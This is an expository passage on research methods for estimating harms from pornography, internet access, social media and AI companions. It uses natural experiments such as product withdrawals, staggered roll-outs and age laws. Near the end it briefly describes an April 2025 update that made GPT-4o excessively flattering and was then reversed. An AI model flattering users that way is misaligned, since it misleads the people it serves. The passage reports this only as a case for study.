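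Kutchinsky found stronger evidence in West Germany, which legalized pornography in 1973. Between 1971 and 1989, rapes by strangers fell by 38% and group rapes by 57%. Victims are more likely to report these crimes than other rapes, so a growing reluctance to go to the police probably doesn't explain the drop. In Sweden, reported rape rose, but the whole increase after 1975 was in completed rapes indoors. These include rapes by partners and dates, which women had become more willing to report.

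Kutchinsky's main opponent, the psychologist John Court, argued that rape had risen wherever pornography was liberalized. Court's table listed the Copenhagen rate as rising from 8.88 per 100,000 people in 1964 to 16.32 in 1974, but the official figure for 1974 was 8.51. Donnerstein, Linz and a colleague reprinted the table uncorrected in a 1987 book, even though they cited the article in which Kutchinsky had exposed the error.

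Diamond and his colleagues later studied the Czech Republic, where pornography spread after communism fell in 1989. Reported child sex abuse decreased and reported rape stayed about the same. But the police, the courts and the economy were changing too, and because the whole country changed at once, there was no comparison group. These studies are good evidence against a large, rapid increase in rape, but weak evidence that pornography prevents sex crimes.

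### Two commissions, two verdicts

Two US government commissions judged the evidence. The first, which Congress created, reported in 1970 that it had found no evidence that explicit material played a significant role in causing crime. It recommended repealing the laws that kept such material from consenting adults. The second, under Attorney General Edwin Meese, concluded in 1986 that sexually violent pornography contributes to sexual violence. It reached the same conclusion, with less confidence, about nonviolent material that degrades women, and called for stricter enforcement of obscenity laws.

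Both commissions had experiments, surveys and crime figures to consider, but not the same ones. The 1970 commission had paid for new research, including Kutchinsky's early work in Copenhagen and the three-week experiment in which men lost interest in pornography. Zillmann later pointed out that the men may have lost interest because they ran out of new films. By 1986 there were experiments with violent material, and the Meese commission also heard from victims and police officers. Such testimony can show that a rapist used pornography, but not whether he would have committed the rape without it.

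The commissions also differed on whether laboratory findings were enough to draw conclusions about crime. The first wanted evidence about crime itself before restricting what adults could see. The second admitted that drawing conclusions about sexual violence from laboratory aggression required assumptions that the experiments couldn't support, but held that common sense justified them. Judith Becker, a psychologist who had spent years studying sex offenders, and fellow member Ellen Levine dissented because they didn't think the research proved a causal link.

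### The arrival of the internet

The internet gave economists a better natural experiment, because it reached some places before others. *Pornography, Rape, and the Internet* (Kendall, 2007) compared American states from 1998 to 2003. An additional 10-percentage-point rise in internet access went with a fall of about 7.3% in reported rape. Of 25 other crimes, only prostitution showed a similar pattern. The effect on rape was concentrated among offenders aged 15 to 19. People of that age mostly lived with their parents, and the internet had made it much easier for them to view pornography in private.

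In *Broadband Internet*, Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2013) found the opposite in Norway, where internet use substantially increased reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes. They used a public programme whose limited funding meant that broadband reached different areas at different times between 2000 and 2008. Nolte (2017), in *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder*, studied western Germany, where households more than 4,200 metres from a telephone distribution point couldn't get ordinary broadband. He found that broadband reduced child sex abuse and had no effect on rape.

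| Study | What varied | Comparison | What else could explain the result | Reported crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutchinsky, Denmark | Legal status | Before and after | Attitudes to minor offences, willingness to report | Rape steady, several other sex crimes down |
| Diamond, Czech Republic | Legal status and supply | Before and after | The end of communism | Rape steady, child abuse down |
| Kendall, United States | Internet access | States with faster and slower growth | Other uses of the internet, computer ownership | Rape down |
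| Bhuller and colleagues, Norway | Broadband | Areas with earlier and later access | Online contact between strangers, reporting | Rape and other sex crimes up |
| Nolte, Germany | Broadband | Places near and far from a distribution point | Online contact between strangers, reporting | Child abuse down, rape unchanged |

The findings conflict partly because none of the three internet studies measured how much pornography individuals watched. People also use the internet to meet strangers, some of whom are dangerous, and this could increase rapes even if nobody watched pornography. Bhuller and colleagues call this a matching effect. Online dating may have mattered more during the Norwegian roll-out than in the earlier American period.

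Changes in reporting can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. In a hypothetical region with 1,000 rapes a year, victims report 20% of them, so the police record 200. After broadband arrives, the true number falls to 900, but online support groups encourage more victims to come forward. If 25% now report, the police record 225. Recorded rape has risen by 12.5% while actual rape has fallen by 10%. Bhuller and colleagues examined reporting behaviour, police investigations and convictions, and found no sign that reporting explained their result. In a later version of the German study, *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime Offenses*, Nolte ruled out reporting and matching as explanations.

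The estimates also have weaknesses. Kendall adjusted for computer ownership, which is closely correlated with internet access and was associated with more rape in his data. When two such similar measures have opposite associations with rape, neither estimate is very trustworthy. Nolte estimated that each percentage point of broadband availability prevented 0.059 cases of child sex abuse per 10,000 people. Average availability rose by 84 points, which would imply about five fewer cases per 10,000, but the police had recorded only about one per 10,000 before the roll-out. His estimate therefore can't hold for the whole roll-out.

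The Norwegian study has the most convincing checks on reporting, but it estimates the effect of internet use and describes pornography only as a possible reason for the increase. A researcher who found more self-harm in towns that got a general-purpose chatbot early would have the same difficulty attributing the difference to companionship.

### Harm in a small minority

Surveys measure pornography use directly, but confounding is again a problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) pooled 22 studies from seven countries. People who used more pornography reported more sexual aggression, and the association also appeared in studies that followed people over time. *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media on aggression-related thoughts, feelings, attitudes* (Burnay, Kepes and Bushman, 2022) also linked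 sexualized media to aggression, especially when the media were violent.

Christopher Ferguson, the sceptic from the dispute over violent games, disagrees. He and Richard Hartley reviewed more than 50 studies, according to Hartley's university (UTSA, 2020). In *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (2020), they found no association between nonviolent pornography and sexual aggression, and a weak one for violent pornography. They couldn't tell whether violent pornography makes men aggressive or aggressive men seek it out. Better-designed studies tended to show weaker associations, as in the research on violent games.

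The reviews agree more about violent pornography than about other pornography. *The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men* reports a survey of almost 2,000 men. Those who watched violent pornography more often were slightly more likely to have committed sexual violence in the past year, but watching pornography in general was not significantly linked to it.

Malamuth has argued that such averages hide a greater risk among some men. In his "confluence model", the men most likely to be sexually aggressive combine hostility towards women with a taste for impersonal sex, and heavy pornography use adds to the risk mainly among them. In a large survey of American students, he and his colleagues found much more sexual aggression among high-risk men who used pornography very often than among those who seldom did. Among most other men, aggression varied little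 with how often they used it.

A trial could easily miss harm that affects only a small share of users. Suppose aggression scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a product raises the scores of 5% of its users by 5 points, or 0.5 SD, but has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 points, or 0.025 SD. Researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If they could recruit only susceptible people, 63 in each group would be enough. If the product also lowered everyone else's score by about 0.26 points, the average effect would be zero, regardless of how many people took part.

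Researchers therefore need to say beforehand who they think is susceptible, just as they need to choose a scoring method in advance. A strong association among high-risk men still wouldn't show that pornography makes them aggressive, because the most aggressive of them may also like pornography the most. When Taylor Kohut and two colleagues followed Croatian teenage boys over time, they did not find that pornography use led to sexual aggression, even in boys with the predispositions Malamuth describes, so his claim, though plausible, remains unproven.

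For AI companions, the susceptible group might be people with a history of psychosis or severe depression. Researchers cannot learn much about these people's risk from trials that exclude them, even if those trials find little harm on average.

### What age checks changed

Since 2023, 25 American states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults, for example by checking an identity document. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking visitors from nearly all of these states. The laws look like an ideal natural experiment, as long as they reduce viewing.

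*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google searches to study the effects of age-verification laws. Three months after a law took effect, searches for the largest site that complied were down by 51%, while searches for a large site that ignored the law were up by 48%. People also searched for virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, an American think tank, found that searches for "VPN" jumped by 47% in the week a law began and stayed high for about 20 weeks.

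Searches are a poor measure of use, partly because someone who connects through a VPN appears to be searching from somewhere else. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, instead used browsing records from about 555,000 devices whose owners had agreed to tracking. They compared states before and after Pornhub's withdrawal with states where it was still available. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites,

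- 50 were already on sites that ignored the law,
- 30 continued on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs,
- 10 moved to sites that ignored the law,
- 10 disappeared from adult sites.

Time spent on Pornhub fell by 54%, so a researcher who had tracked only that site would have greatly overestimated the effect. The records leave out private browsing windows, which probably hide a good deal of viewing. They also cover only adults, and Brown and colleagues found conflicting clues about teenagers. Viewing fell by a smaller share among adults under 25 than among those aged 25 to 44, but it fell more on computers in homes with children than on those in homes without.

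Viewing across all adult sites fell by only about 8%, which makes it hard to use the laws to study harm. If ending all viewing would reduce sexual assaults by 10%, and harm is proportional to viewing, these laws would reduce assaults by only 0.8%. Ordinary changes in crime and reporting could easily hide a difference that small. Researchers also lack browsing records for the teenagers whom legislators wanted to protect.

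## What can sudden changes to AI products show?

People who lost access to Pornhub could move to another site, so the age-check laws changed viewing only a little. But the maker of an AI companion can alter or remove it for every user on the same day. Such a change is a natural experiment because the users didn't choose the date. If thousands of them become more distressed in the same week, break-ups and bereavements can't explain it, since those happen to different people at different times. But when everyone loses the companion at once, there are no unaffected users to compare them with, so researchers compare the users with their own past.

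### Forecasting what would have happened

An interrupted time series compares an outcome's level and trend before and after a dated event. Researchers measure the outcome every day, for example the share of posts on a forum that express anxiety, and fit an equation to it:

expected share on day t = a + b·t + c·x + d·A + e·A·t

The event happens on day 0, so t is negative before it. A is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards.

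- a is the baseline level.
- b is the prior trend, the daily change before the event.
- x is how far a control forum, which the event didn't affect, is from its usual level that day, and c is how closely the two forums move together.
- d is the jump at the event.
- e is the change of slope after it.

In an invented forum, 5% of posts express anxiety at baseline, and the prior trend adds 0.01 percentage points a day. On day 0, the share jumps 1 point to 6%, and the slope changes by −0.1 points a day. By day 10, the old trend would have reached 5.1%, and the equation gives 5.1 + 1 − 1 = 5.1%, so the rise has disappeared. If bad news has also pushed the control forum 0.4 points above its usual level and c is 0.5, the researchers expect the share to be 0.2 points higher with or without the event, so they don't attribute that increase to the company.

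The forecast from the old trend and the control forum estimates what would have happened without the product change. It is correct only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else happened to these particular users at the same time.

### Thirty disruptions

In the broadest study of this kind, *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) searched company announcements and news reports and found 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company disrupted its users' relationships with an AI companion. In 11 cases, the company withdrew a character, a model or the entire service. In others, it changed the underlying model, limited the number of messages or restricted what people could talk about.

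The researchers found a clear date and an active enough Reddit forum for 19 of these events. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. Software classified each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and scored the language of grief. The control forums were about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The researchers fitted all 19 events in one model, which moved the estimate for a forum with noisy data towards the average of the others.

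| Expression | Immediate change in odds, average event | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

These are changes in odds, so if 5% of posts expressed anxiety before an event, about 5.5% did afterwards. The interval for suicidal thoughts includes zero, but Do and colleagues still report the increase because they used a different rule, which allows about 5% of the reported effects to be in the wrong direction. An increase is therefore more likely than a decrease, but the evidence is weaker than for anxiety.

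The increases were larger when a company cut off something users relied on to keep the relationship going. Compared with milder events, the odds of suicidal expression were 46% higher and the odds of loneliness 35% higher, after allowing for each forum's trend. Loneliness also rose more when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations. The extra stress shrank by about 0.4% a day, which would eliminate it after roughly two weeks, about when the data end.

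### Other explanations for the increases

Apart from shutdowns and complete losses of access, events were listed only if users had a documented negative reaction. This selection would produce an average increase even if product changes had no effect. Suppose companies make 100 harmless updates, and by chance users become gloomier after half and more cheerful after the other half. A researcher who keeps only the updates that users complained about will mostly keep those followed by gloom. This problem affects the comparison between severe and mild events less. All the mild events had to provoke complaints to be listed, but many of the severe ones did not, so the selection probably made the gap between them look smaller.

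An update may also change who posts. After the Replika update described below, posts on the app's forums rose from 93 a day to 374. Suppose 5% of the regular posts express anxiety both before and after the update, and the 281 extra posts come from users who write only when they are upset. If 8% of those extra posts express anxiety, the overall share rises from 5% to 7.3% even though nobody has become more anxious. Researchers could reduce this problem by following only accounts that posted both before and after the update.

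The classifiers are another weakness. Developers trained them on forums such as r/SuicideWatch, and in earlier tests they were right about 90% of the time. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts express suicidal thoughts and the classifier labels 90% of each kind of post correctly. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 but wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900. An 11.5% increase in the odds of a flag means about 109 more flagged posts. This could happen with no new suicidal posts if the error rate on ordinary posts rose from 10% to 11.1%, perhaps because people were writing that the company had killed their companion.

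The timing of a change may also be related to users' distress. Companies made 15 of the 30 changes at least partly for safety or legal reasons, and some of these followed alarming news that could have upset people. For example, Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors after a 14-year-old user's suicide. The shutdown of Moxie, a companion robot for children, is a better natural experiment because its maker closed after a funding round failed, which had nothing to do with how the children felt.

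Even a real increase in a forum's average doesn't show how many people got worse, or by how much. Jaime Banks surveyed individual users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023 with about a week's notice. She obtained ethics approval within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American, and heard from 58 people. Many described deep grief, although they knew that the chatbot was not a real person. But Banks had no measurements of their mood from before the announcement. To have those, researchers would need to be following a group of users already when a company announces a change.

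### When Replika removed erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. Users could still talk to their companions, but many found them cold or felt that the companions had become someone else. De Freitas and colleagues examined 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February that year. Before the change, positive and negative posts were about equal in number. Afterwards, there were 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes some users' reaction as grief.

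Loneliness might increase every February because of Valentine's Day, so the researchers compared posts in the same forums with those from the previous year. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023 but fell by 1 point after the same date in 2022, a difference-in-differences of 12 points. The researchers also looked at a harmless Replika update in June 2023, after which the negative share fell by 4 points. These comparisons make the season or a general dislike of updates unlikely explanations, but they don't rule out the possibility that new people posting contributed to the rise.

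Posts containing terms related to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. The researchers also checked the software's classifications by reading some posts. Of 100 posts classified as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 60 linked it to the change in Replika. Posts classified as joyful had also increased, but many of these were ironic or nostalgic.

Because forum posts couldn't establish causation, De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn, on a 100-point scale. The average was 8 if the companion stayed the same and 51 if it became cold and rejected them. If the company let them go back to the old version, the average for the cold companion fell to 39. In another experiment, users expected to mourn even after an improvement that let their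 companion love hundreds of other people at once. But people who imagine a loss may overestimate how badly they would take it.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Many users objected, and the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest that followed, written by 381 accounts over nine days. Some people described the change as losing a friend, and one said that without GPT-4o her companion was no longer himself. Since Lai studied a protest movement, her results can't show how common such feelings were.

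*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the week after GPT-5's release, 27% of posts on ChatGPT's main Reddit forum were complaints about the new model or missing conversations. At least 30% of these complaints involved emotional support or attachment, although OpenAI had estimated that only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. A small share of use can therefore account for a large share of the distress when a product changes.

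*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used an interrupted time series to study r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people with romantic AI companions. The forum's tone had been getting more positive before the August release, changed little at first, and then gradually became more negative. The sampling method may have contributed to this pattern. Between October and December, the researchers downloaded the forum's highest-scoring and newest posts, then added others by the same users. The newest posts were probably all from after the release, while many older ones were included because they were popular. If popular posts are more cheerful than ordinary ones, the forum would seem to become more negative even if its mood stayed the same.

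It is also unclear what upset people, because users lost a familiar personality, the ability to choose a model and, in some cases, old conversations in the same week. Many called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports no statistically detectable difference in empathy scores between three generations of GPT models. Perhaps people missed a style that these scores don't capture, or resented having no choice. Some of the people Lee and colleagues studied preferred GPT-5 because it flattered them less.

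OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. It had announced the withdrawal on 29 January, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). The withdrawal makes a poor interrupted time series for three reasons. Distress could begin with the announcement, so the days just before the withdrawal are not a normal baseline. Some users were already building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so not everyone lost their companion. The withdrawal also came the day before Valentine's Day, which could itself affect users' distress.

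### Losing a companion and having one

All these events measure the harm of losing a companion, which is different from the harm of having one. People can grieve after a good marriage ends and feel miserable after quitting cigarettes, so distress after a loss doesn't show whether the thing they lost was good or bad for them. It can reflect dependence, real benefit, or both.

In an invented example, two people rate their well-being out of 100. A companion helps one of them and harms the other.

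| | If she had never had one | While using it | Two weeks after losing it | A year after losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion helps her | 50 | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| Companion harms her | 50 | 40 | 25 | 50 |

Both people lose 15 points when the companion disappears, so a study that stops after two weeks can't distinguish them. A year later, the first is 10 points worse off than when she had the companion, and the second is 10 points better off. A long follow-up could therefore show whether the companion had helped or harmed each person, but only if both recover fully from the loss and neither finds a new companion. Do and colleagues stopped after 14 days, and many of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed recreated their companions, some on other platforms.

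The same evidence can support opposite policies. Some users described an "emotional void" after a Chinese rule against AI services that cause emotional dependence took effect in July 2026, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). A regulator could take this as proof of dependence and a user as proof that the companion was helping, and both could be right about different people. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some users loved GPT-4o and that it was harming others.

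Participants in trials that ask people to give up AI voluntarily know when they will get it back, which makes stopping less like a bereavement. The harm of sudden loss still matters to a company that has to retire a model. The Replika experiments suggest that the company should let people keep the old version for a while, and the forum data suggest that practical help reduces loneliness. But neither finding shows whether people should have an AI companion at all.

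To study that, researchers need events that give people a companion or make an existing chatbot more like one. Dai and colleagues found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began rising steadily after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. They don't claim the model caused this, because OpenAI also introduced a memory feature in April and a more advanced voice mode in July. More posts about attachment also don't necessarily mean more harm. Among posts about ChatGPT's positive impact, the share about mental health rose from 14% before the release to 41% after it.

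### Outages, releases and a rollback

An outage would make a better experiment because it is unplanned and usually too short for users to grieve the loss of their companion. If the service failed at eight in the evening, researchers could compare people who normally talk to a companion in the evening with people who normally do so in the morning. If the evening users phone friends instead, the companion may have been replacing human contact. If they sit alone and feel worse, it was probably providing company they otherwise lacked. The company can't measure this through the app during an outage, so participants would already have to be answering daily questions on their phones.

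Internet researchers have used failures in this way. *Characterizing and Improving the Reliability of Broadband Internet Access* (2017) relies on spontaneous faults because secretly degrading people's connections would raise ethical problems. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, but researchers used it to study programmers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that Italian programmers who belonged to an organisation released less software, but finds no clear change in their overall activity. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that productivity immediately fell by 8.7%, and notes that the true effect on people who lost access was probably larger because others used VPNs. During an outage, someone who misses a companion chatbot could just as easily open another chatbot.

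A staggered release provides a comparison group that still has the old product. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared the countries. A chatbot company could stagger the release of a warmer model or a longer memory in the same way. The groups must be similar, though. OpenAI let business and education customers keep GPT-4o inside custom chatbots for seven weeks after other users lost it, but people using a chatbot at work are a poor comparison for people who lost one they confided in.

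The most promising event to study may be an April 2025 update that mistakenly made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI reversed within days. The update changed what people were exposed to without taking their companion away, and researchers can check for effects both when it began and when it ended. Suppose 8% of the people who discuss their relationships with ChatGPT quarrel with somebody in an ordinary week, 9% during the update and 8% after the rollback, while the figure for people who use it only for programming stays at 6%. Few other events would raise quarrels in only the first group and then lower them again just when the update was reversed. The update was too brief to reveal slow harms such as isolation, and some people began testing the chatbot for fun once the update was in the news.

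| Event | What it could measure | What the company would need to share |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | What people do without the companion for an evening | Exact times and regions of the failure, each user's normal hours |
| Staggered release | The effect of a more companion-like chatbot | The date each account received it, how the company chose the order |
| Flattering update and rollback | The effect of a few days of flattery | The model version behind each reply, each user's topics before the update |

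All three designs also need a measure of well-being from outside the conversations. A flattering chatbot might encourage people to confide more, so they could send more messages about their distress without being more distressed.

No published study appears to have measured how the April 2025 rollback affected users' well-being. Do and colleagues include the update in their list of 30, but their model gives each event a single starting date and doesn't estimate the effect of a reversal. OpenAI has already done research on the scale such a study would need. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used software to classify more than 3 million conversations, followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for three months and surveyed over 4,000 people.

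Outsiders often don't know when a model has changed. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which covers 150 Japanese and English posts from 48 hours around the August switch, identifies unannounced changes as an obstacle to longer studies. If a company adjusts its chatbot three times in a month, a researcher who knows of only one adjustment will attribute the effects of all three to it. A public log with the date of every change would prevent this without requiring the company to release any conversations.

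## What can laws, age limits and gradual roll-outs show?

A law takes effect on a published date, so researchers know when it changed people's access to a product, whereas they often have to guess the date of an unannounced chatbot update. Laws also affect teenagers, whom experimenters mostly leave out. Lind, Schueller and Odgers (2026) found 40 experiments that restricted social media use, and none included anyone under 18. Much of the evidence on the effects of keeping teenagers away from AI companions will therefore have to come from age limits and laws. The methods for analysing these come from research on older media, including studies of Facebook's effect on students' mental health and Fox News's effect on elections.

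### Facebook reaches one college after another

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. Between those dates, it admitted American colleges in batches, and students needed a college email address to join. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. It compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change at colleges whose access had stayed the same.

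"Social Media and Mental Health" estimates that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and similar traits put them at higher risk of mental illness, and it grew with the length of exposure.

The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook, mental health would have changed at the same rate at colleges that got it early and colleges that got it late. Facebook didn't choose colleges at random. The early ones were larger and more selective, and their students already had worse mental health. That difference alone doesn't bias the estimate, but if students at selective colleges were also getting more anxious every year, for instance because of competition for jobs, the estimate would count that increase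 as an effect of Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues therefore allowed each batch of colleges to follow its own steady trend. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had had Facebook for different lengths of time.

Staggered roll-outs can also mislead researchers who use early adopters as the comparison group for later ones. Suppose Facebook makes distress at a college 1 point higher than it would otherwise be in the first term, and 3 points higher in every later term. College A gets Facebook in spring and College B in autumn. Between spring and autumn, distress rises by 2 points at A and by 1 point at B. A researcher who subtracts A's change from B's will conclude that Facebook lowered distress by 1 point, although it harmed students at both colleges. The usual statistical model can make such comparisons without the researcher noticing. Braghieri and colleagues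 repeated their analysis with newer methods designed to avoid this problem and reached the same conclusion.

The survey didn't record whether students used Facebook, but its arrival clearly increased exposure. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile. Facebook may also have affected students who stayed off it, perhaps because they missed invitations to parties. If so, dividing 0.085 SD by 0.85, as in an encouragement trial, would give the wrong effect on users (0.10 SD). A roll-out measures the effect on a whole community, which a trial that pays a few people to stop can't do. AI companions could have similar indirect effects, since a teenager who never uses one might still see less of friends who do.

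*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that early Facebook had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content. The study therefore provides little evidence about social media today, and a study of an early AI companion could become outdated just as quickly.

### Fox News and its channel number

Fox News also spread gradually, reaching 20% of American towns between October 1996 and November 2000 as cable companies added it to their line-ups. *The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared votes in 9,256 towns and found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in presidential elections in towns where Fox News had arrived. Attributing this gain to Fox News assumes that, after adjusting for the towns' other characteristics, cable companies hadn't favoured places that were already turning Republican.

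DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because the estimate depends on who counts as a viewer. In a simplified example, the channel adds 0.5 points to the Republican vote, and half its viewers would have voted Republican anyway. If 20% of the town watches, 10% of the town is open to persuasion, and the channel has persuaded 5% of them. If only the 4% who watch regularly count as viewers, 2% of the town is open to persuasion, and the channel has persuaded 25% of them. Researchers studying political chatbots will have the same difficulty deciding whether someone who asked one question counts as a user.

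Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used Fox News's channel number as an instrument, meaning something that changes people's exposure and affects the outcome only through that exposure. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and the number itself is unlikely to change anyone's vote. The effect is calculated as in an encouragement trial, by dividing the difference in outcome by the difference in exposure, but here the encouragement comes from the cable company's numbering instead of a researcher. Among people who watched 2.5 more minutes a week because of the channel's position, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points.

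Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that small changes in channel position lead to small changes in viewing, which researchers can scale up to estimate the effect of Fox News as a whole. Scaling up requires care because the effect per minute must shrink as people watch more. Dividing 0.3 points by 2.5 minutes a week gives 0.12 points for each weekly minute. If every minute counted equally, watching an hour a night would shift the vote by 50 points, which is hard to believe.

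The instrument would be invalid if cable companies had given Fox News a low number in towns where people already liked it. Martin and Yurukoglu found that channel positions were unrelated to the demographic traits that predict viewing and voting, and to how much local satellite customers watched the channel. Satellite customers don't use the cable company's numbering, so if they had also watched more Fox News in towns where its cable number was low, the number would probably have reflected local taste.

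A chatbot's position on a messaging app's screen could be a similar instrument, if the company moved it for reasons unrelated to how users felt. Whether a phone comes with a companion app preinstalled would be a worse instrument, because the choice of phone also depends on family income.

### Did Australia's law keep children off social media?

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Before anyone uses such a law to study mental health, they need to check that it reduced exposure and find out what replaced it. It may not have done so, since earlier screen-time laws in China and South Korea failed, according to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*

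eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) is the first report of an evaluation by Australia's online safety regulator, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its lead academic partner. It compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and about three months afterwards.

| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
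| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |

Use fell much less than account ownership because children can watch some platforms without logging in or borrow someone else's account. About 13% of the children had an account before the law and none afterwards. Most of that group still used a restricted platform, and only 3% of all the children had both lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms. Among the children who still had an account, half said that a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age.

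The number of accounts a company removes is a poor measure of exposure, because one child can have several accounts or open a new one. iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* reports Meta's figure of 1.5 million for the first year. Audience figures are more useful. Reuters' *One-fifth of Australian teens still use TikTok, SnapChat after social media ban* (2026) cites industry data showing that use of TikTok and Snapchat among 13- to 15-year-olds had fallen by February, although more than 20% still used them.

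As with the age checks on pornography, such a small drop in use makes any effect very hard to detect. If giving up social media improved a child's mood by 0.2 SD and the law made 4.4% of children give it up (the fall in use in the survey), the average improvement would be only 0.009 SD. Researchers would need about 200,000 children per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Most children told eSafety that their well-being had changed little or not at all, but they would probably have said so whether or not social media was harming them.

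The survey also can't show whether the law caused the increase in messaging, because it had no comparison group. By the second survey, the children were several months older and a new school year had begun. A child who has just started secondary school may well send more messages.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, used teenagers aged 16 and over as a comparison group. The share who used social media every day fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80% to 89% among the older teenagers. The difference-in-differences is large, at −18 percentage points, but daily use may have been changing differently in the two age groups even without the Act.

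The main analysis avoided this problem with a regression discontinuity, which compares people just under and just over a cutoff. Someone aged 15 years and 11 months differs little from someone aged 16 years and 1 month, except that the law restricts only the younger one. If daily use otherwise changes smoothly with age but jumps at the 16th birthday, the law is the likely cause. This assumes that use would not have jumped without the law.

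Barnes and colleagues estimated a difference of −5 percentage points at the cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to 83. That interval includes almost every possible effect. Of the 408 teenagers who completed the follow-up, only 87 were close enough to the cutoff age to be included in this analysis, 49 just under it and 38 just over. The researchers had planned their sample to detect a jump of 45 points, far larger than the change eSafety observed.

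Neither survey suggests that children moved from social media to AI companions. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. In Barnes's survey, more teenagers thought their use of AI companions had fallen since the law than thought it had risen. But most were still on social media, so they had little need for a replacement. A stricter law might have a different result. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to survey young Australians four times, which may show whether any effects on mental health appear later.

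Figlio and Özek (2025) studied a school phone ban in Florida by comparing schools where pupils had used their phones a lot before the ban with schools where they had used them less. Suspensions rose at first, and test scores improved only in the second year, so a three-month study would have found the rise in suspensions but not the improvement in scores. School bans cover only part of the day, so researchers studying how phones affect mental health also have to check whether pupils use their phones more in the evening to compensate.

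### Turning 18 on Character.AI

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors took effect in November 2025. Because the ban ends for each user on their 18th birthday, researchers could use a regression discontinuity to study the effects of access. No completed study appears to have done this or otherwise estimated the ban's effect on teenagers' mental health.

Researchers would start with a large group of people aged about 17 to 19 and their true dates of birth. They would measure each person's loneliness and use of the app, and fit an equation:

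expected loneliness = a + b·m + j·A + k·A·m

Here, m is the number of months since the person's 18th birthday (negative before it), and A is 0 before the birthday and 1 afterwards. This is the equation for an interrupted time series, with age in place of calendar time. Fitting it gives one line for the 17-year-olds and another for the 18-year-olds, and j is the gap between the lines at the birthday. People closest to their 18th birthday get the most weight. The researchers would also fit the equation to app use, to check that access really changes at 18.

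But other things change on the same day. An American who turns 18 can vote, sign a contract, consent to her own medical treatment and get past the age checks on pornography sites. If any of these makes people more or less lonely, the jump at 18 includes that effect too.

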